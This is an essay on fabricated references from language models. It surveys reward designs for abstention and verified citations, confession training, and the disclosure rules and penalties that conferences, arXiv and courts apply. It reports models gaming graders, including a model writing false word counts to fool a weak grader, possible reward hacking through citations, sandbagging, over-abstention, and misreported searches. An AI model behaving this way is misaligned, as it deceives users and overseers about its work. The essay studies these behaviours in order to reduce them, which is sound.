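Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that changing incentives cannot eliminate hallucination. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, always has to produce another token. They argue that it has no mechanism for withholding an answer and that its probabilities reflect how familiar a sequence is, not whether it is true. They recommend an outside program that checks each answer against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if it fails. They report that their version prevented every false answer in their tests.

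"I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, which weakens this argument. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn from its training data when to produce that phrase, but they regard this as another text pattern, not as knowledge of its own ignorance. That distinction matters little to a user who wants fewer fabricated references. Ferrando and colleagues also found that strengthening an internal pattern for unfamiliar names made a small model decline questions, so at least some models have a signal that training can build on. The advice to check answers against outside sources is still sound for references, because suitable databases exist.

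The timing of the increase is harder for the grading account to explain. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi tested twelve open models on 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. The models came from three families, each with a base model and versions saved after three later stages of training. The first stage trains the model to imitate example answers, the second trains it on preferences between answers, and the third produces the released model. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation.

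For questions about obscure but real works, the estimated rate of fabricated answers rose from 5% in base models to 57% in the released ones. Across all questions, the odds of a fabricated answer were 10 times the base level after the first stage and 17 times after each of the next two. Most of the increase therefore came while models were imitating examples, before anyone had rewarded them for their own answers. Kalai and colleagues could reply that developers also choose training data with benchmark scores in mind, but grading would then influence the models less directly.

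Some of the increase happened because base models seldom cite anything, and an answer without citations can't contain a fabricated one. One base model gave citations in 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for its released version.

The wording of the request also made a large difference. Asking for citations raised the rate in post-trained models from 34% to 74%, whereas asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised it only to 45%. Naboulsi considers two explanations. One is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a stand-in for a goal, which here would be an answer that looks well sourced, while doing worse at the goal itself. The other is that post-trained models follow instructions even when they can't do so accurately. Naboulsi can't tell which explanation is right because the study didn't vary the reward during training.

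Naboulsi built a simple scorer that rated answers on features such as the number and format of citations, but not on whether the cited works existed. It rated a released model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs with equal numbers of citations. Training a model with such a scorer would teach it to cite more, whether or not it had more real works to cite.

### Rewards for abstention

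The obvious remedy is to reward a model more for abstaining than for giving a wrong answer. Most experiments with such rewards use general questions or mathematics, so they provide only indirect evidence about references.

Many methods for training models to abstain use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) compares two ways of scoring. The two-way reward gives a correct answer 1 and anything else −1, so training doesn't favour "I don't know" over a false answer. The three-way reward gives abstention 0, so training favours it over a false answer. Abstention soon fell to almost nothing with the two-way reward but stayed at a meaningful level with the three-way reward.

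The three-way reward is equivalent to a penalty of 1. It should teach a model to leave out a reference with a 30% chance of being real but include one with a 60% chance, so a user would still get some fabricated references.

A fixed reward for abstention can also make models abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes models that began doing this early in training and never recovered. Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times, gets seven answers wrong and abstains once. The average score is −0.875, so the abstention is well above average and becomes more likely. This happens whenever the attempts are a mix of only wrong answers and abstentions, even if the model would have found the right answer with more attempts. Once all eight attempts are abstentions, they score the same, so the model stops learning from that question.

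Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, try to avoid this by adjusting the reward for abstention during training. They estimate the model's confidence from its repeated attempts at a question. On AbstentionBench, which tests whether models abstain when they should, their method scored best in five of six categories with no loss of accuracy. But it beat the fixed three-way reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

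The size of the reward matters too. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstention significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. Those experiments included competition mathematics, where a model can often check its own work. It can't check a half-remembered title in the same way, so rewarding abstention could lose more correct answers for references.

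### Rewards for accurate confidence

Another approach is to have the model state how confident it is and reward it for being right about that. A common rule subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the reference is real and 0 if it isn't. For a reference with a 30% chance of being real, the expected penalty for stating a confidence of *q* is

0.3(1 − *q*)² + 0.7*q*².

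The average loss is lowest, at 0.21, when *q* is 0.3. A model that reported 95% confidence would lose about 0.63 on average, so the rule rewards it for reporting its real level of confidence.

Such a reward wouldn't necessarily reduce the fabrication rate, because the model could list the same references with a warning beside the doubtful ones. The reward could still reduce misrepresentation, because the warnings would tell the reader which references to check. This argument rests on incentives, and the gain has not yet been measured for references.

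Kalai and colleagues point out that exact probabilities can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". They suggest testing the model's behavior instead of its stated probabilities. The tester asks the model to answer only when its confidence is above a given level, then checks whether errors fall as the level rises. For references, a tester could ask only for papers that the model is at least 50%, 75% or 90% sure exist.

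### Rewards for references that pass a check

Several projects reward a model for references that pass an automatic check. In these projects the model can search or is given documents, so the results may not carry over to closed-book use.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to find the source for a passage of a published paper. The model could take up to five actions, such as searching or reading about a paper, before choosing one of the papers it had retrieved. The reward depended only on whether this final choice was the paper that the passage's author had cited, so a suitable alternative counted as wrong. Every choice also had to match a record in Semantic Scholar. Because this rule prevents the model from submitting fabricated references, a low fabrication rate wouldn't show that the model had learned to recognise them.

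*DR Tulu* (2025) uses a more flexible reward for long research reports. One part is the share of cited identifiers that match a source the model has retrieved. If a report cites ten and eight match, it scores 0.8 on this part. Deleting the two that don't match raises the score to 1, but so does deleting nine and keeping one that matches. For the second part, another model judges whether the sources support each claim. This discourages deleting good citations, because an uncited claim gets no marks if it needs a citation and full marks otherwise.

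The reward in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds 0.5 when a correct statement has the right citation and subtracts 0.5 when it has the wrong one. If a missing citation scores 0, adding a citation raises the expected reward whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The method also rewards refusals when the supplied documents don't contain an answer.

*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews and replies to them, shows that designers already expect models to exploit citation rewards. Its reward penalises answers with more than 3.5 citations per source and typically limits the list to two to five references. The reward also gives a point when the citations in the text exactly match the reference list. A fabricated work listed in both places would pass that test, so the reward needs its separate check against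 outside sources.

### How a better score could mislead

Training a model against a fabrication score can lower the score in several ways, and only some of them help the user. The invented figures below show a model before training and four possible results.

| Result of training | Famous real works | Obscure real works | Fabrications caught | Fabrications missed | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
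| Before training | 200 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 40% |
| Recalls more papers | 230 | 170 | 100 | 0 | 20% |
| Prefers famous works | 380 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 20% |
| Cites less | 160 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 20% |
| Passes the checker | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20% |

A preference for famous works is the most predictable side effect of this training, because models recall highly cited papers best and a penalty for errors makes those papers the safer choice. This preference isn't dishonest, but it makes the model less useful for finding work the user doesn't already know.

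Honesty can require a model to cite less, by leaving out references it doubts. But a model could also have a low fabrication rate because it hardly cites at all. In Naboulsi's study, three of the original base models mostly stopped citing when asked for citations, and their estimated fabrication rate fell from 9% to under 1%. Naboulsi attributes this partly to their failure to follow the instruction, not to restraint. Testers should therefore report both the share of references that are fabricated and the number of real ones that remain.

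The most serious problem for a test of honesty is that the model could learn to pass the checker. Training would reward any fabrication the checker misses, such as a real title with invented authors or a real DOI on an invented paper. Even with a perfect check that each paper exists, training would reward a model for citing real papers that are irrelevant to its claims.

Errors in the checker can also distort training. Naboulsi first looked up citations in databases, then had a language model with web search review those that the databases hadn't confirmed. In a sample checked by hand, 12 of the 60 citations labeled fabricated were not fabricated, and only 12 of 20 that the databases had confirmed were correct. A training reward based on this process would sometimes penalize the model for citing a real paper and sometimes reward it for a false citation. The wrong penalties would probably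 fall most often on real papers that are hard to find online, which would strengthen the model's preference for famous works.

The reviewing model's standards also shifted during the study. The share of citations it labelled fabricated rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of citations hardly changed. During training, a shift like this would change the reward for the same behaviour.

Rewarding a model for abstaining can also teach it to misrepresent what it knows. A model that abstains too readily may say it knows of no suitable paper when it could name one. This is as false as presenting a doubtful paper as certain, but a fabrication score doesn't measure it. A tester could check for this by asking neutrally, in fresh sessions, about papers the model left out. If the model consistently recognises a paper it claimed not to know, training has made its references more reliable but its account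 of what it knows less reliable.

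## Disclosure by models and by the people who use them

Search and training can stop a model from fabricating a reference, and disclosure deals with the fabrications that remain. A model can tell its user which references it is unsure of, and an author can tell an editor or judge that a model helped with a document, or that somebody has checked every source. These statements reduce fabrication only if they lead someone to look up a reference or leave it out. Otherwise they mainly establish who is to blame when a reference turns out to be false.

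### Labels on individual references

A chatbot with search could label each reference as opened, seen only in search results, or recalled from memory. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers clearly separate retrieved references from generated ones, and that a system that can't find a source should report this instead of inventing the details. Software should assign the labels from the search record, because models sometimes report searches they didn't run.

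Tay, a librarian in Singapore, describes how search tools for academics can enforce such labels. The tool gives each paper it retrieves a tag, such as R1, and the model cites papers by tag in its answer. A script then checks the tags against the list of retrieved papers. If any tag doesn't match, the model has to try again. Otherwise, the script adds the full references. Tay ran 100 references from two of these tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a checking service. It flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works with faulty records. With a sample of 100, the true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 3%.

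A script like this prevents fabrication. A label such as "from memory" leaves a fabricated reference in place, but it can save the user work. If a model opened 15 of its 20 sources and labelled the rest, the user can start by checking those five. A confidence rating serves the same purpose, but its usefulness depends on how well the model can detect gaps in its own knowledge.

### Training a model to confess

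OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for training a model to report its own faults. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives more for admitting it.

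In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. In its confession, it then admitted that it had not met the requirement. OpenAI had deliberately used a grader that was bad at counting. During training, the model got better at fooling the grader, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

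*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might happen. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. If a false denial in the confession also has a 50% chance of passing, the model does better by confessing as long as the grader accepts an honest admission more than half the time. That should be easy, because a model that cheated can point to exactly what it did.

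OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, including hallucination. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is not the share of faults that went unconfessed, which also depends on how often the model misbehaved:

share of faults unconfessed = 4.4% / share of answers with a fault.

The model admitted to 91% of the faulty answers if half of all answers contained a fault, and to 56% if only one in ten did.

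Almost all the missed faults came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. If that also holds for references, a model should confess to those it had reason to doubt, but not to those it wrongly believed were real. Confessions would then help to separate misrepresentation from ignorance. However, neither of OpenAI's posts gives a separate result for references.

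A grader that can't look anything up can't tell whether a model is right to admit that "reference 3 may not exist". The model could probably score well by adding to every list it writes from memory that it hasn't verified the references. This would be true, but readers still wouldn't know which references were fabricated. A tester should therefore measure whether the model flags fabricated references more often than real ones.

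Giving the grader access to a library catalogue would solve this problem, but the developer could then penalise fabricated references directly. OpenAI makes the same point about rule-breaking in general. Confessions seem more useful for questions that a catalogue can't answer, such as whether a model took a claim from the source it cites or added the source afterwards.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training. Training made the model more likely to admit that it had failed to meet an objective when it had misbehaved, but made little difference when it hadn't. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, where the model often admitted that it had given wrong answers but left out why. A model could confess to doubtful references in the same incomplete way, admitting that two were doubtful without explaining that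 it had added them to reach the five the user wanted.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) tries to separate reporting from answering more completely. It trains an honest "persona" in a small set of extra parameters, which stay switched off while the main model writes its answer. The paper notes that this training can't affect the main model's behaviour, whereas confession training changes the parameters that the model uses for ordinary work. A habit of confessing may also be hard to preserve. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) calls the disclosure of failures "unstable under reinforcement learning" in its subtitle, although it studied a controlled reporting behaviour and doesn't claim to show how common the problem is in practice.

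Confessions don't make the original answer more reliable. OpenAI says they reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. A developer could use them to remove doubtful references before the user sees the answer. But if the developer also penalised the model for those references during training, the penalty would again discourage confession.

### Declaring AI use

Most rules for authors call for disclosure of AI use. Xu and colleagues list *Nature*, *Science* and the engineering publisher IEEE among those that require it. In November 2025, ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, announced that it would reject papers without a full review if they used language models extensively and didn't disclose it.

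The NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook requires less disclosure. Authors don't have to document help with spelling, grammar or editing, but they are responsible for every reference, and hallucinated citations violate the conference's code of conduct. An exemption for editing could cover some of the uses that cause fabrication. The retracted *PNAS* commentary, for example, used Copilot only to format its references, which many people would call editing.

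A declaration also does little to help an editor decide which papers to check. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 75 of the 86 researchers who answered the question said they used AI tools for research. If they all declared it, almost every paper would carry the same statement.

Some people also break such rules. NeurIPS (2026) used a commercial detector to enforce its AI policy for position papers, and decided to desk-reject 178 submissions, or 18.4%. It requested evidence of substantial human involvement for another 123. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 398 reviewers broke rules on language models that they had explicitly agreed to follow. The conference rejected 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. Neither conference's rules were about references, but the ICML case shows that explicit agreement doesn't guarantee compliance.

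Certifying that every reference exists is more useful than declaring AI use, because an author can't honestly certify the references without checking them. This advantage depends on whether people do check.

### Why human checking fails

Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers, and 39 of the 94 who gave valid responses (41.5%) said they copied BibTeX entries without checking them. Most respondents got their entries from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, and few copied them from other papers. An unchecked entry from Google Scholar usually describes a real paper, perhaps with a wrong year or title, so this habit explains bibliographic errors better than fabricated references. More relevant to fabrication are the 13 of 75 AI users (17.3%) who cited AI-suggested papers without reading them.

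Reviewers don't make up for this. The 76.7% who did not check references thoroughly were 23 of only 30 reviewers, so the true share could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. If three reviewers read each paper and each independently had a 76.7% chance of not checking thoroughly, 45% of papers would get no thorough check. Yet about 85% of the fabricated references in one set of biology preprints survived peer review. The fields differ, but even reviewers who consider themselves thorough probably don't look up every title.

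Fabricated citations go unchecked partly because authors trust the tool or database that supplied the reference, and reviewers trust the authors. Of the 94 respondents, 86 said authors were mainly responsible for accurate citations, and only 3.2% named reviewers. Lack of awareness doesn't seem to be the cause, since 41.3% of AI users said they came across hallucinated citations often or very often. But 44.4% of respondents said they would check a suspicious reference privately or ignore it, so nobody else would learn about it.

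People may also exaggerate how careful they are. Xu and colleagues point out that 86.7% of respondents claimed to verify references, which is hard to reconcile with the 41.5% who copied entries unchecked. The researchers recruited people through social media and by email, so respondents may care more about citations than most people do.

### Automatic checks and penalties

An automatic check can find fabricated references without depending on anyone's promise. For its 2026 conference, ICLR used a program to look up the references in its submissions in several databases and through a web search. The program produced many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a paper's title into English, so at least three people looked at each paper with flagged references. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication, and authors could appeal (ICLR, 2026). It desk-rejected 779 of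 its 19,525 submissions for all reasons, but doesn't say how many of these had fabricated references.

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) put the computing cost of one large scan at about four cents per paper, which would come to roughly $780 for all of ICLR's submissions. Confirming the flagged citations costs far more because people have to do it by hand.

The timing of the check matters too. ACL, a conference on language processing, checked the final versions of the papers it had accepted for 2026 and found more than 100 that cited nonexistent works. It rejected them and later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process. By the time of the rejections, some authors may already have booked their travel. Reviewers had caught many fabricated references earlier, but evidently not all. A check at submission would have found most of these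 papers sooner, and authors who saw the results could have corrected innocent mistakes before the deadline.

ACL's rule applies whether a person or a model invented the reference, so nobody has to prove which one did. The rule doesn't settle how severe the penalty should be. After fabricated references were found in NeurIPS 2025 papers, Jessica (2026) asked in *machine learning research is not serious research* whether a conference should retract such papers or let their authors correct them, and what one invented reference implies about the rest of a paper.

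arXiv relies more on penalties. In May 2026 it clarified that authors could face a one-year ban if there was "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked a model's output, for example because it included hallucinated references. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that this was a matter of enforcement and not a new rule. Authors can ask for reinstatement after the ban, but arXiv requires some of them to submit work that has already passed peer review, typically until they have done so three times.

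arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. It uses a detection program and also takes complaints from readers. Research integrity experts welcomed the policy but warned that arXiv might be unable to police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). A severe penalty won't deter many authors if they think they are unlikely to be caught.

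### Courts since *Mata v. Avianca*

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal court already certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers nevertheless cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers at first stood by the decisions and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had "doubled down" instead of correcting the record.

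Some judges then added their own rules. Gabriel Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, ordered parties to disclose any generative AI tool they had used and how they used it, as Legal Dive reported. He withdrew the order almost a year later because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule but declined to adopt one. National Law Review argues that such rules only repeat Rule 11, which covers fake citations whether a person or an AI wrote them.

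Florida's 2026 rule instead requires filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited" (quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). This also duplicates existing duties, but unlike an order to disclose AI use, it specifies the check a lawyer has to make.

The number of known cases has grown quickly. Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content, usually fake citations. It also includes a few where nobody confirmed that AI was used.

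| Date | Cases worldwide |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The December figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the October figure from Vaquill, a legal data company. The database grew by about five cases a day in both periods, so the increase may have levelled off during 2026, although the date a case enters the database isn't the date of the decision. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) reports 76 confirmed or suspected cases in Britain by early September.

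Of the 1,492 US cases in October, Vaquill counted 587 that involved lawyers. Four were from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to that point. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of them. In the 158 with a recorded penalty or fee award above $1, the median was $3,000.

The increase doesn't prove that sanctions fail, because more lawyers use AI than in 2023 and judges and opponents are more likely to look for fake cases. Changes in the models may also have contributed. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts and found that newer ones often hallucinated more.

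Professional sanctions also can't deter most of the people involved, because 885 of the US cases concerned people who represented themselves and had no licence to lose. They may not have access to the databases needed to check a citation. Princeton CITP suggests that courts consider giving everyone free access to legal opinions, which would also make automatic checks more reliable.

Courts are more lenient with lawyers who are honest after a mistake. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lesser penalty if she had been more forthcoming. This encourages lawyers to admit fabrications, but by the time they do, the court and the other side have already spent time on the fake citations.

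### A corrected government report

The "Make America Healthy Again" report is a useful case for comparing these rules. When journalists exposed its fabricated references, the White House blamed "formatting issues" and issued a corrected version. But formatting errors can't explain why the report cited an article that its supposed author never wrote.

| Rule | What it could have done |
|---|---|
| Declaration of AI use | Made readers suspicious of the whole list, if officials had used AI and said so |
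| Certification of references | Made a named person responsible, and prevented the errors if that person checked |
| Penalty after publication | Deterred carelessness, if officials expected someone to check |
| Automatic check before publication | Flagged the nonexistent works, whoever or whatever wrote them |

An automated title search would very likely have flagged the JAMA Pediatrics article credited to Katherine Keyes, but it would not have caught the report's quotation errors.

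Correcting a document takes more than replacing its false references. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, lawyers deleted the fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. The court found that this did not correct the filing and called it a cover-up. By that standard, a corrected report should also remove every claim that rested on a fabricated source or find new support for it, and tell readers what has changed.

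### Finding out whether a rule works

No published study appears to measure fabricated references before and after a rule about them. *Nature* and *Science* set out their policies on chatbots in 2023, and the rate of fabricated references in biomedical papers rose more than twelvefold between then and late 2025. Disclosure rules have clearly not been enough to stop the increase, but the rate might have risen faster without them.

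*The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science* (2026) uses a method that could help. It studied a different arXiv rule, under which established authors endorse new ones. arXiv tightened this rule for most fields on 21 January 2026, six weeks after doing so for mathematics. On 21 January, the study's outcome measure fell by 20.0% in computer science and 18.6% in physics, with no clear change in mathematics. This makes it less likely that something else happening on arXiv that day caused the drop.

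For references, researchers could compare a conference that introduces a rule with a similar one that doesn't. They would run the same checking program on both conferences' submissions in the years before and after, and calculate

effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀),

where *A* is the share of papers with a fabricated reference at the conference with the rule, *B* is the share at the other, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. Suppose the share falls from 2.0% to 1.2% with the rule and rises from 2.0% to 2.6% without it. The estimated effect is −0.8 − 0.6, or a reduction of 1.4 percentage points. It makes sense to count papers instead of references because fabrications cluster. At one computing education conference in 2026, *Testing Our Foundations* found 17 in only seven papers.

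The researchers should examine papers both at submission and at publication. If the rule makes authors more careful, submissions will contain fewer fabricated citations. If it only removes bad papers, the decrease will appear only in published papers. A similar comparison for arXiv's ban would have to account for the change in endorsement four months earlier, which may have altered who submits.

A randomised trial would give a clearer answer. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process, and could divide submissions into four groups. Authors in the first group would follow the existing rules. Those in the second would also have to declare AI use, those in the third to certify their references, and those in the fourth to run an automatic check and see the results before the deadline. If 1% of papers normally contain a fabricated reference, each group would need about 4,700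 papers for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.5%. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* reports 21,575 submissions for NeurIPS 2025, which would be enough for all four groups. If the group that certified its references submitted as many fabricated references as the group under the existing rules, certification would do little more than establish who was to blame.
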